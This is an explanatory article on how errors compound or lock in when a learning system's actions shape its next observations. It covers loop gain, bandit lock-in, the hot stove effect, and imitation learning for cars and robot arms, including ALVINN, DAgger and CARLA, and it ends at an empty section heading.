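# Self-reinforcing errors when a model's actions determine its next observations

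## How a model's error can shape the evidence it sees next

When a machine-learning system acts, its actions partly determine what it observes next. A self-driving car that steers left gets its next images of the road from further left. A recommender that shows a user ten thrillers learns how that user responds to thrillers, but not to poetry. When such a system makes an early mistake, its later observations come from a situation that the mistake helped create, and they may correct the mistake, leave it unchanged or make it worse. This problem occurs in cars and robot arms that learn by imitation, cameras that control where they point, software that directs police patrols, recommenders, and agents built on language models. Psychologists and economists have studied similar problems in people, and much of the theory comes from their work.

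### The loop

In each cycle, the system receives an observation and updates its belief, meaning its current estimate of the part of the world it cannot see directly. Its policy, a rule that is usually learned, then maps what it has observed to its next action. That action changes the world, or the system's place in it, and so changes the next observation. A setting in which a system's output changes its next input is called a closed loop.

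The neuroscientists Ahissar and Assa argue in *Perception as a closed-loop convergence process* that animals also perceive in closed loops, even when they are just seeing or touching. The brain moves the eye or finger, and the movement changes what the sense organ receives. In one of their examples, objects in different places can bend a rat's whisker by the same amount, and the rat can tell them apart only by the angle to which it has turned the whisker. Interpreting an observation in a closed loop therefore requires taking into account the action that produced it.

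An image classifier normally works in an open loop, meaning its labels do not affect which photographs it sees next. At an error rate of 1 percent, it mislabels about ten of every thousand photographs, and no wrong label makes another more likely. But if the same classifier controls a camera that follows wolves, and it labels a husky as a wolf, the camera follows the husky. The next hundred frames then show the husky, and the camera does not record the wolf on the other side of the clearing.

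### Loop gain

How much harm a mistake does depends on what one trip round the loop does to it. Let e(t) be the size of the error at step t, and let d be a small fresh error that enters at every step, from a noisy sensor, say. In the simplest case

e(t+1) = g·e(t) + d

where g is the loop gain, the factor by which each trip round the loop multiplies an error. Starting from no error at all, with d = 0.1, the equation gives:

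| Loop gain | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| g = 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| g = 1.2 | 0.74 | 2.6 | 18.7 |

With g = 0.8, the error settles at d/(1 − g) = 0.5, where each step removes a fifth of the error, or 0.1, and adds 0.1 of new error. With g = 1, old errors don't fade, so the new ones add up. With g = 1.2, the error reaches 18.7 after twenty steps. The twenty new errors account for only 2 of that, and the rest comes from the loop amplifying them.

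A gain below 1 keeps the error bounded but does not remove it. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, derives this result for a neural network inside a machine's control loop. A conventional controller keeps the loop stable, but a network with slightly wrong parameters still causes a lasting shift in the states the machine visits. Lippi's formula for the shift is d/(1 − g) with matrices instead of numbers.

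Real feedback loops rarely have a fixed gain. A self-driving car may correct small errors near the centre of its lane but amplify them once it has drifted to positions missing from its training data. This is a case of covariate shift, where the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on.

### An error that stays because nothing tests it

An error can also last without growing. Lock-in occurs when the evidence a system gathers in its remaining time will not correct an error. This can happen even to a very simple learner.

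Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two options. Option A always gives a reward of 0.5. Option B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, so B is better on average. The learner starts with the correct value for A and a uniform prior over B's reward probability, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. It chooses B whenever its estimate of B's average reward is at least 0.5, and A otherwise.

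After s wins and f losses on B, the estimate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). This is at least 0.5 exactly when s is at least f, so whether it falls below 0.5 depends only on the lead, s − f. The lead starts at 0, and each try of B raises it by one with probability 0.7 or lowers it by one with probability 0.3. The first time the lead reaches −1, the learner switches to A. Payouts from A give no information about B, so the estimate of B never changes again.

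How likely is this? It is a version of the gambler's ruin problem, which asks how often a gambler goes broke even in a favourable game. Let h be the probability that the lead ever drops one below its present value. Either the next try is a loss, with probability 0.3, and the drop has happened, or it is a win, and then the lead has to drop by one twice over. So

h = 0.3 + 0.7h²

which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The lead rises by 0.4 per try on average, so it has a real chance of never falling back, and that rules out h = 1. The learner abandons the better option for good with probability 3/7, about 43 percent. Most of the damage comes at once: in seven of ten such cases the very first try of B fails, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the learner never looks again.

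Now suppose B is the worse option, with a payout probability of 0.3. The equation becomes h = 0.7 + 0.3h², whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 1, so the learner always finds its mistake. This takes 2.5 tries on average and reduces the expected total payout by 0.5. The opposite mistake reduces the expected payout by 0.2 in every round from then on.

This learner gives no weight to what it would learn from trying B. A learner that plans ahead would give B more chances, and the 43 percent would fall. It would not fall to zero as long as the learner values later payouts less than present ones, because a long enough run of early losses would still make it stop trying B. Exploring forever, which means continuing to take some actions that look worse now in order to learn something, does remove the permanent error. Trying B once every hundred rounds would eventually correct the error, and where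 B really is worse, it would lower the average payout by 0.002 per round.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove a general result about learners that always take the option that currently looks best. Such a learner can get stuck forever if and only if the true situation has a "decoy". A decoy is an alternative, not ruled out by the learner's information, in which an option that is actually inferior would be the best one and would yield the same reward as it does in reality. In the example, the decoy is a world where B yields 0.3. A would be the best option there, and A yields 0.5 in both worlds, so a learner that keeps taking A gets no evidence about which world it is in. If B really does yield 0.3, there is no decoy, because B is not the best option in any world where it yields 0.3.

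The theorem guarantees only that the chance of getting stuck is above zero, and Slivkins and colleagues note that this chance can be quite low. They also identify settings where a learner does well without deliberate exploration, mainly those where payoffs follow a simple rule across situations and the situations vary enough to test the learner's estimates.

### The hot stove effect

A model that favours options it rates highly tests its overestimates but may not test its underestimates. Researchers who study human learning call this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which was burned on a hot stove lid and then would not sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any process that repeats what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and that the bias is strongest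 against risky or novel options. People and organisations can therefore appear to avoid risk even when they do not dislike it. Denrell and March also found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning weakens the effect, but makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

A learner's estimate of an option can be biased even if the learner never avoids the option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers someone who draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero, then draws ten more if the first two look good but only one more if they look bad. If the first two payoffs average +1, the ten extra draws bring the expected average down to 1/6, whereas if they average −1, the single extra draw brings it up only to −2/3. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the expected final average is −0.141, and about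 59 percent of learners end up with an average below zero. Each learner simply averages the payoffs they saw, so the bias comes entirely from how many they chose to draw, and it fades if they keep sampling.

Applying Bayes' rule does not fully prevent these errors. Denrell proves that learners who use it estimate payoffs correctly on average across all the options they might meet, but that when payoffs and prior beliefs follow normal distributions, more than half of them underestimate the payoff, while a minority overestimate it by a wide margin, which balances the average.

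Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that survives extensive experience. In *Lessons for artificial intelligence from the study of natural stupidity* (2019), they list learning from the results of one's own decisions among three broad causes of bias that people and machine-learning systems share.

### Three routes to lock-in

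The two-option learner locks in through **ungathered evidence**, meaning that it never tries the option that would reveal its error. Language models can do the same, even on tasks that are arguably easier. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice among three options with payoffs of 75, 50 and 25. In the main version the payoffs had no noise, so trying each option once was enough to find the best. The researchers then named the worst option "Highest" and the best "Lowest". On a version of the task about recommending clothes, the open model OLMo 3.1 32B had the largest possible loss, which means that it chose the worst option practically every time. Nothing it saw contradicted the label, because a payoff of 25 looks reasonable to a model that has tried nothing else. The models tried other options far more often when payoffs were below zero.

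Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly explored and did nearly as well as a standard exploration algorithm, though it too lost heavily when misleading clothing names drew on its general knowledge. Warning the models about the labels and telling them to explore made them try more options. This combination usually helped when the labels were misleading and hurt when they were accurate. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, so the extreme results are more reliable than the small differences.

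Older models similarly stuck to one option even when no names were misleading. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek two options that each produced a reward a quarter of the time. At the least random setting, the models chose the same option at least 80 times out of 100 in 90 to 97 percent of runs. This did not lower their expected reward, because the options were equally good. When Wang and colleagues made one option better, it was also the one the models tended to pick first, so the experiment does not show how much reward the models would lose by starting with the worse option and sticking to it. Training may not fix the problem. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on this type of choice problem did better on average than the untrained model, but they more often reached a point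 after which they never chose the best option again.

More data would correct the errors of all these learners, but not errors caused by **misread evidence**, where contradicting evidence arrives but the system explains it away or ignores it. The clearest analysis is *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018), which describes a team member who thinks too highly of himself and is disappointed by the team's results. He concludes that his colleagues are weaker than he thought, so he takes more control. This makes the results worse, and he blames his colleagues again.

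In their leading example, output in each period is

a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise

where a is the person's ability, φ is some condition of the world that he has to learn about, e is his action, and L is the loss when the action does not match the condition. Let the true values of a and φ both be 0, and let him be certain that his ability is 1. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each unit of mismatch costs half a point (the economists use a smooth curve).

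If he keeps his action at 0, which is correct, average output is 0. He expected 1, so he attributes the shortfall to external conditions and infers that φ is −2/3, the value that reconciles his inflated view of his ability with the results. If he then moves his action to −2/3 to match this belief, the mismatch with the true φ lowers his output by a third of a point. To explain the new shortfall he has to believe φ is about −1.1, so he moves his action again. Each round multiplies the error in his belief by 2/3 and adds another 2/3. This is the loop-gain equation with g and d both equal to 2/3, and the error settles at 2, three times what it was before he acted on what he learned. Heidhues and colleagues also prove that higher stakes make the problem worse. In this example, if each unit of mismatch lowered output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the final error would be 5 instead of 2.

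At φ = −2 he expects an average output of −1 and gets −1. Even with an endless record of such outputs, he would have no statistical reason to doubt his model, because the noise he infers has the distribution he expects. He could catch the error by varying his action, since his predictions for other actions are wrong, but his misreading of the evidence leads him to see no point in doing so.

An underconfident person does much better. If he is certain that his ability is −1, his belief about φ settles at 2/3 and he loses only a third of a point. His loss is small because acting on too optimistic a view of the world brings bad results, which make him less optimistic.

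This all assumes that he never revises his opinion of himself. Heidhues and colleagues defend this assumption with psychological evidence that people resist lowering their self-views. In a laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, letting biased participants experiment and gather new information was sometimes counterproductive, which supports the prediction. A machine can fail in the same way whenever one part of its model is wrong and does not change while the other parts keep updating. For instance, a robot with a badly calibrated camera may keep adjusting its estimate of where the table is.

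The remaining route is **irreversible action**, where the system changes the world before the correction arrives. For example, a controller might drain a tank because a faulty gauge reads too high. An hour later, a second gauge shows the true level and the controller corrects its estimate, but better inference at that point cannot restore the water.

### Loops within an episode and loops across retraining

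These loops operate on two timescales. The shorter is a single episode, which is one run of a task from start to finish, such as a drive or a conversation. During an episode the policy usually stays fixed, and an error affects later steps through the state of the world or the system's memory. In a language model, this often happens through the context, the text the model is given at a step, including its own earlier outputs. Resetting the car or starting a new conversation generally breaks the loop.

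In a retraining loop, developers deploy a model, record what happens and train the next version on those records. If a lender's model wrongly rejects applicants from one town, the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. The next version trains without their outcomes and keeps rejecting applicants from that town. This loop works like the two-option example, but with months between rounds. Resetting an episode doesn't remove the error, because it is in the model's parameters, which every copy shares. The urn model of predictive policing describes a loop of this type, in which records from past patrols determine where the next patrols go.

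A system that learns while it works runs both loops at once, and they can interfere. Lippi treats the machine's motion as the fast loop and the updates to the network's weights as the slow one, and derives an upper limit on the size of the updates. Above that limit, the network reacts to temporary disturbances as if they were permanent, and the machine starts to chatter. In simulations of a single stiffening joint, slow and bounded updates corrected a drift that a frozen network could not. Lippi also describes what he calls the identifiability trap, in which a controller that holds the machine steady removes the movement the network needs to learn how the machine behaves.

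## Small steering errors in cars trained by imitation

One way to teach a car to steer is to record a person driving and train a network to give the same steering command for the same camera image. This is called behavior cloning, training a policy to copy recorded expert actions without any practice of its own. The recordings cover only the places where the expert drove, so they may not show what to do when the car steers slightly differently and ends up somewhere else.

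### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and each of its 30 output units represented a steering direction. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network trained on the images and the driver's steering. ALVINN could then steer at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, even on parts of the road it had not trained on.

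Pomerleau foresaw that a network trained this way would sometimes stray from the middle of the road when it drove by itself, without having learned how to return. A good driver stays in the middle, so the recordings contain no examples of getting back to it.

He solved this by generating the missing examples in software. A program shifted each image sideways in steps of 25 centimetres, seven to the left and seven to the right, so that the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres from its real position. It also adjusted the steering command for each shifted image. For example, a view from a metre too far to the right came with a command to steer further left. Each real image therefore produced fifteen training examples, including the original.

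Training on a long straight road could also make the network forget how to take curves, because the images were nearly identical. To prevent this, Pomerleau kept a pool of 200 examples, in which each new batch of fifteen replaced the ten examples the network already handled best and five others chosen at random.

After training on the shifted views, the model responds to a small displacement with a command that reduces it, which brings the loop gain below 1. But the method works only where someone can calculate the right correction, as they can from geometry for a van on an empty road. Shifting pixels cannot show how another driver would react to a car that has drifted into the wrong lane.

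### How one mistake becomes many

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* how much harm missing examples of recovery can do. Suppose a drive has T steps and, in situations the expert reaches, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability ε. Each step receives a penalty between 0, when all is well, and 1, when the car is off the road. The policy's total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

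The proof splits the run at the policy's first mistake. Until then, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in situations the expert reaches and ε still applies. Adding up the error probabilities over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be in situations the expert never reaches, where ε doesn't limit the policy's error rate. In the worst case, every remaining step has a cost of 1. Each of the T steps therefore has at most a Tε chance of adding 1 to the expert's cost, so the total extra cost is at most T × Tε.

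This worst case can occur. For example, suppose a drive of 100 steps starts at a fork. The expert always goes left, where the policy makes no mistakes. The right fork leads to a track that is not in any recording, and every step on it carries a penalty of 1. If the policy goes right in one drive out of ten, its average error rate on the expert's drives is 0.001, because the fork is one step in a hundred. Its expected total penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals T²ε.

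In a more ordinary case, the policy has the same chance of a mistake at every step. If this chance is 1 percent and the first mistake takes the car off the road for good, the car is still on the road after t steps with probability 0.99^t. Over 100 steps, the expected number of steps off the road is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 37

If the car undoes every mistake at once, the expected number is Tε = 1.

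| Chance of a mistake per step | Steps in the drive | Expected steps off the road, no recovery | Expected steps off the road, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

If the car does not recover from its errors, doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the total penalty at the lower error rate but only triples it at the higher one. The increase is smaller at the higher rate because the car has usually left the road well before the end.

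Most real mistakes fall between these extremes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines u as the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. The paper proves that the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert needs five steps to get back on the road, u is about 5, so the 100-step drive with a 1 percent error rate has an extra cost of at most about 5.

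In the linear bound, ε is the error rate in situations that the policy itself reaches, whereas behavior cloning makes the error rate low only in situations that the expert reaches. The linear bound also depends on mistakes being recoverable. If the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. Learning how to recover does not help with this kind of lock-in, because the action is irreversible.

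### Training on the car's own mistakes

A policy will have a low error rate in the situations it reaches only if its training data includes them. In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a simple way to collect this data for short tasks. Developers train one policy for the first step, let it act, then hand control to the expert for the second step. They train a second policy on what the expert does there, and repeat the process for each later step. If an early policy makes a mistake, the later ones learn from the expert how to recover. But this requires a separate policy for every step, which is impractical for a task as long as a drive.

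DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets a similar result with a single policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the developers record the situations it reaches. In some versions, the expert takes control at a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks from round to round.
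3. For each of these situations, the expert gives the action that he or she would have taken. The car does not carry it out.
4. The developers add these examples to all the earlier ones and train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

If the car drifts towards the edge of the road in one round, the next policy trains on the expert's corrections for that position. These corrections are on-policy data, meaning they come from situations that the learner's own actions led to. Keeping the older examples stops the policy from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds.

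DAgger's guarantee is stated relative to ε*, the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on the situations from all the rounds. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one trained policy has an error rate of at most ε* plus a term of order 1/T in the situations it reaches itself. With about u times as many rounds, at least one has an extra cost of at most uTε* plus a constant.

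In the proof, each round tests the current policy on the situations its own driving leads to. Retraining on the situations from all earlier rounds is a "no-regret" method, meaning its average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. If that average is low, at least one policy must have had a low error in the situations its own driving led to.

The guarantee is weak if no policy of the chosen type can handle all the situations that come up, because ε* is then high. The proof also requires a type of loss function that is possible with linear models but generally not with deep networks, although Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well even when this requirement isn't met. The number of rounds above assumes unlimited driving in each round. With only a few drives per round, the number of rounds that Ross and colleagues can prove is enough grows with T².

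Far fewer rounds were enough in their experiments. They trained a linear policy to steer a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person provided the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Behavior cloning did not improve with more laps because the person's laps were so similar. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. Both methods used the same number of examples, so the improvement came from the situations those examples showed. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which chose at random among policies from different rounds, still led to about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

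Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the expert. Under the cloned policy, Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right next to it. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but later ones learned from the expert how to get free. On stages about 4,250 units long, Mario travelled 3,030 units on average under the best version, in which the expert's share of control halved every round. When the expert controlled only the first round, the average was 2,980. They suggest that too much of the data then showed Mario stuck in the same place.

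DAgger helped less with handwriting recognition, where the system reads a word one letter at a time and uses its last guess to help with the next. Reading each letter separately gave 82 percent accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as an extra input raised accuracy to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. In this task, only a small part of each input depends on earlier guesses, so there is less feedback to correct.

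Bagnell also describes a small aircraft that was trained with DAgger to fly between trees using camera images, and that flew almost as well as a human pilot. Many of its remaining crashes happened because it lacked memory. It would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one.

DAgger's main drawback is that it needs an expert available in every round. The expert's job is also harder than ordinary driving. Drivers usually steer partly by noticing how the car responds, but here the car follows the policy, so the expert has to give the right command quickly without that feedback. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider this impractical in many settings.

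DAgger can also be dangerous because it collects corrections for mistakes by letting the policy make them. When a kart falls off the track in the racing game, the game puts it back in the middle, but a real car might hit someone. Giving the expert more control reduces the risk but can slow learning. In the Mario experiment, when the expert's share of control fell by only a tenth per round, performance was still improving after 20 rounds.

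### The car that stays stopped

With ALVINN and the kart, the danger is that a steering error grows. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a different failure that they call the inertia problem, where the car stops and does not start again.

In one study, networks learned to drive from recordings made in CARLA, a driving simulator. The expert they imitated was a program with complete information about the surrounding traffic, while the networks received only a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary at the next moment, for instance because it is waiting at a red light. A network can therefore predict the expert's action well by learning that a speed of zero means no acceleration. Once that network stops the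 car, its speed input is zero, so it doesn't accelerate and the car stays stationary.

Suppose a recording at five frames per second shows a car waiting at a light for 30 seconds, and the driver presses the accelerator only in the last frame. A policy that never accelerates from a standstill is right in 149 of the 150 frames, or 99.3 percent. It is wrong in the frame where the car should start moving, because it gives more weight to the car's speed than to the green light the camera shows.

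Codevilla and colleagues counted the drives that timed out after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. In most scenarios, the best results came from 10 hours of recordings rather than 50 or 100. Their explanation is that most extra driving repeats common behaviour, so the number of examples grows faster than their variety.

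The remedy was to make the same network also predict the car's speed. Predicting speed from an image requires the network to detect visual cues such as traffic lights and free space ahead, which it can then use for driving instead of relying on the measured speed. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the share of successful drives from 66 to 90 percent on empty roads and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic, though the dense-traffic result varied a lot between runs. In regular traffic it made almost no difference (54 against 56 percent). Some cars still failed to start again after stopping.

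Researchers disagree about the cause of such failures. De Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that cloned policies confuse causes with correlations, and Codevilla and colleagues adopt this explanation. Spencer and colleagues argue that the problem is covariate shift. In their example, a car's policy has learned that the last action predicts the next one, so if the car brakes once by mistake as it approaches a yellow light, it keeps braking. They point out that the learner in this example can observe everything relevant, so cloning would find the right rule given a flexible enough policy and unlimited data from every kind of situation.

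The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If Spencer and colleagues are right, developers need to train the car for the situations it actually reaches. Spencer and colleagues accept that the policy can fail even with unlimited recordings if the expert responds to something the car cannot sense, such as a gesture outside the camera's view.

### When recordings are enough

Behavior cloning often works well despite these problems. Spencer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three regimes of covariate shift, based on whether the chosen type of policy can match the expert exactly and whether the expert's recordings cover the situations the learner reaches.

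| Regime | Can the policy match the expert? | Do the recordings cover the learner's situations? | Extra cost of cloning | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to zero with enough data | More recordings |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though some are rare | At most CuTε or T²ε, whichever is less | A simulator and the existing recordings |
| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε | An expert on call, as in DAgger |

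C is the largest ratio between how often the learner reaches a situation and how often the expert does. If a position near the kerb makes up 2 percent of the learner's driving but 0.1 percent of the expert's, C is at least 20. With C = 20, u = 1, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost of cloning is at most 2, compared with 10 in the general worst case and 0.1 in the ideal linear case.

In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose to close this gap with a family of methods called ALICE. In one version, developers run the policy in a simulator, estimate how many times more often it reaches each situation than the expert did, and weight the expert's recorded examples by that ratio. The frames near the kerb would count twenty times as much. They then retrain the policy and repeat, because the new policy reaches different situations. The expert doesn't have to provide new corrections.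 If the reweighted training error is ε and the estimated ratios are accurate, the extra cost is at most uTε.

ALICE cannot help in the hard regime, because if the expert never went near the kerb, there are no examples to give more weight to. Its advantage is also mainly theoretical so far. Spencer and colleagues found that the common benchmarks they examined were in the easy regime. On seven simulated control tasks, with 25 expert runs each, plain cloning nearly always scored within the expert's margin of error, so ALICE had little to improve.

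### Do long drives always cost more?

In the quadratic bound, ε stays the same as drives get longer. In practice, developers start with a number of recorded drives, and longer drives contain more decisions to learn from. Under favourable assumptions, this additional training data removes the extra factor of T.

Suppose developers have 1,000 independent recorded drives and a million candidate policies. The expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and one candidate matches the expert exactly. Training selects a candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of every recorded drive. How often will the selected policy make a mistake on a new drive?

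A candidate policy that makes a mistake in at least 1.7 percent of drives has at most a 0.983^1000 chance, or about 4 in 100 million, of getting through all 1,000 recorded drives without one. Even with a million candidates, the chance that any such policy passes is at most about 4 percent. So with 96 percent confidence, the selected policy makes a mistake in fewer than 1.7 percent of new drives. This bound does not depend on the length of the drives.

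A mistake can still ruin the rest of a drive of T steps, which adds a cost of at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most 0.017T, which is 1.7 for a drive of 100 steps and 17 for one of 1,000. This limit grows in proportion to T, not T². If a crash instead adds a cost of 1 and nothing else counts, the limit is 0.017 however long the drive is.

This is consistent with the quadratic bound. In the fork example, a policy that takes the wrong road in a tenth of drives has an error rate of 0.001 when drives have 100 steps. With 1,000 steps, the same policy has an error rate of 0.0001 because the fork is a smaller part of each drive. T²ε therefore grows only tenfold, from 10 to 100.

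The result holds only under certain assumptions. If no candidate matches the expert, some error remains even with unlimited recordings, and it can compound. If the policy uses separate parameters for every step, the number of candidates grows exponentially with T, and the extra factor of T returns. New drives must resemble the recorded ones. Actions must also be discrete, because a network can copy "left" exactly but not a precise steering angle. With continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially, in robot arms as well as cars.

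Errors therefore do not always compound in imitation learning. Where these assumptions hold, a long drive alone is not a reason to keep an expert available for queries. The kart experiment did not meet them, since a linear function of a small image could not exactly reproduce a person's continuous steering, and more laps from the expert did not help.

### Why scores on recorded drives can mislead

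The easiest way to test a driving policy is to compare its commands with a human driver's on recorded drives. This is an open-loop test, because the next image always comes from the human's drive, whatever the policy does. Even a policy that would drift off the road is therefore tested from the human driver's position in every frame. Bagnell notes that in the kart game, the learner's error on recordings it had not trained on was close to its training error, yet the kart kept leaving the track. The policy that never accelerates from a standstill would score 99.3 percent on the red-light recording.

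Closed-loop tests let the policy drive, usually in a simulator, but they can also hide errors. CARLA's original benchmark recorded collisions separately and counted a drive as successful if the car reached its destination, even if it had hit something on the way. Codevilla and colleagues introduced a stricter test, NoCrash, in which any collision above a set force ends the drive and counts as a failure. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, their best network succeeded in 90 percent of drives with moving traffic on the original benchmark. On NoCrash it succeeded in 56 percent of drives in regular traffic and 24 percent in dense traffic. The traffic differed between the tests, so the stricter scoring explains only part of the drop.

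A single closed-loop result can be misleading too. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network twelve times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and found that success rates in traffic could vary by up to 42 percent. Of two such networks they compared in detail, one crashed into other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in the way.

Spencer and colleagues recommend measuring how often the policy disagrees with the expert in the situations the policy itself reaches. The linear bound depends on this error rate. Measuring it requires an expert who can judge those situations, which is easy when the expert is a program, as in CARLA. With a human expert, it has the same practical difficulties as DAgger.

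## Motion errors in robot arms

A learned policy nearly always gets continuous commands slightly wrong, whether they are steering angles, joint angles for a robot arm or target positions for its gripper. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner given n exact samples of a continuous function can predict other values with an error of about 1/n and still practically never predict one exactly. Bounds that count mismatched actions, such as T²ε, are then useless, because practically every action is a mismatch. The outcome depends on whether the small errors shrink or grow as the arm moves.

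### Exponential error in a stable arm

Small errors can fail to fade even if the arm is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues define stability strictly. If two copies of the arm start in slightly different positions and receive the same commands, the gap between them must shrink exponentially, and the effect of changing a single command must also fade exponentially. They assume that this holds both for the arm alone and for the arm under the expert's control, and that the expert responds smoothly and never acts at random. The learner gets recordings of the expert, but it doesn't know how the arm responds to commands and cannot practise.

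Even under these assumptions, they construct a family of tasks in which cloned policies fail badly. A policy can have an error of about ε in the expert's situations, but for any learning algorithm there is a task in the family where the extra cost over H steps is at least proportional to

min(1.05^H · ε, 1/(ML²))

where L limits how steeply the policy's action changes with the arm's position, and M limits how fast that slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. Growth stops at the ceiling 1/(ML²), which is lower for policies that can react more sharply.

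The result covers every algorithm that learns from the recordings alone, including those given the cost function, provided the resulting policy is "simple". A simple policy's action is a smooth function of the present state alone, with either no added randomness or the same randomness in every state. A standard network trained to predict the expert's average action fits this description.

The proof relies on two arms that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. Suppose each arm can move forward and sideways, and let a be the policy's sideways command per unit of sideways error. With one choice of numbers, and a policy that copies the expert's response to forward motion, each step multiplies a sideways error by

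- 1.4 + a in the first arm
- a − 0.9 in the second arm

The first arm's expert uses a = −1.4 and the second arm's expert uses a = 0.9, so each removes a sideways error in one step. But the recordings contain no sideways errors near the target, so they give no information about a. If the policy applies the first expert's correction to the second arm, the error grows by a factor of 2.3 and switches sides at every step.

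No single value of a makes the error shrink in both arms, because a must be between −2.4 and −0.4 for the first arm and between −0.1 and 1.9 for the second. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives a loop gain of magnitude 1.15 in both arms, which makes an error about a thousand times larger in 50 steps.

With a = 0, the first arm has a gain of 1.4, although it is supposed to be stable on its own. Without commands, this arm settles because a sideways error also causes a forward motion that pushes the arm back. The expert's response to forward motion cancels this push, and so does an accurate copy of the expert. The arm can therefore diverge under a policy that closely matches the recordings.

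### What avoids the exponential growth

A policy with memory can handle both arms. It can identify which arm it is controlling by comparing the sideways error before and after one step, and apply the right correction from then on. Even alternating between the two experts' corrections works, because one of them removes the error within two steps.

A policy could also pick one of the two corrections at random at each step. Each time, the error has an even chance of disappearing, and if it doesn't disappear, it grows by a factor of 2.3. After ten steps, it remains in only about one run in a thousand, but there it is about 4,000 times its original size. Simchowitz and colleagues call this "benevolent gambler's ruin". For a broad class of smooth policies with this kind of randomness, they prove a weaker lower bound, in which errors compound only in rare runs.

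Expert recordings can also help if they are spread widely enough around the usual path to include sideways errors and the right responses to them. The performance gap between ordinary behavior cloning and the expert then grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Developers who know how the arm responds could also consider only policies that keep it stable. But if the arm is unstable without the expert, no algorithm that uses only the expert's ordinary recordings can prevent the gap from growing exponentially in the worst case, whatever type of policy it produces.

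In a simulation of the difficult stable system, the cloned policy's performance got worse during training even as its error on held-out recordings fell. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not build up, and the random commands eventually did better than the cloned policy.

A milder problem is the lasting shift that Lippi derives for a network working alongside a conventional controller. He calls the resulting loss of performance the "action error". Near the machine's resting point, this loss is roughly

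½ · h · (shift)²

where h measures how sharply the cost rises away from that point. Doubling the shift therefore quadruples the loss. Lippi assumes that the whole loop, including the network's reactions, remains stable. The two-arm example shows that this assumption needs checking, because an arm can be stable on its own and with the expert but not with the clone.

Lippi also describes an error that arises before deployment. Recording a machine without a controller running is often unsafe, but the controller reacts to disturbances such as gusts of wind. Because its commands are correlated with the disturbances, the network may learn the disturbances' effects as if they were part of how the machine works.

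### Running several actions before looking again

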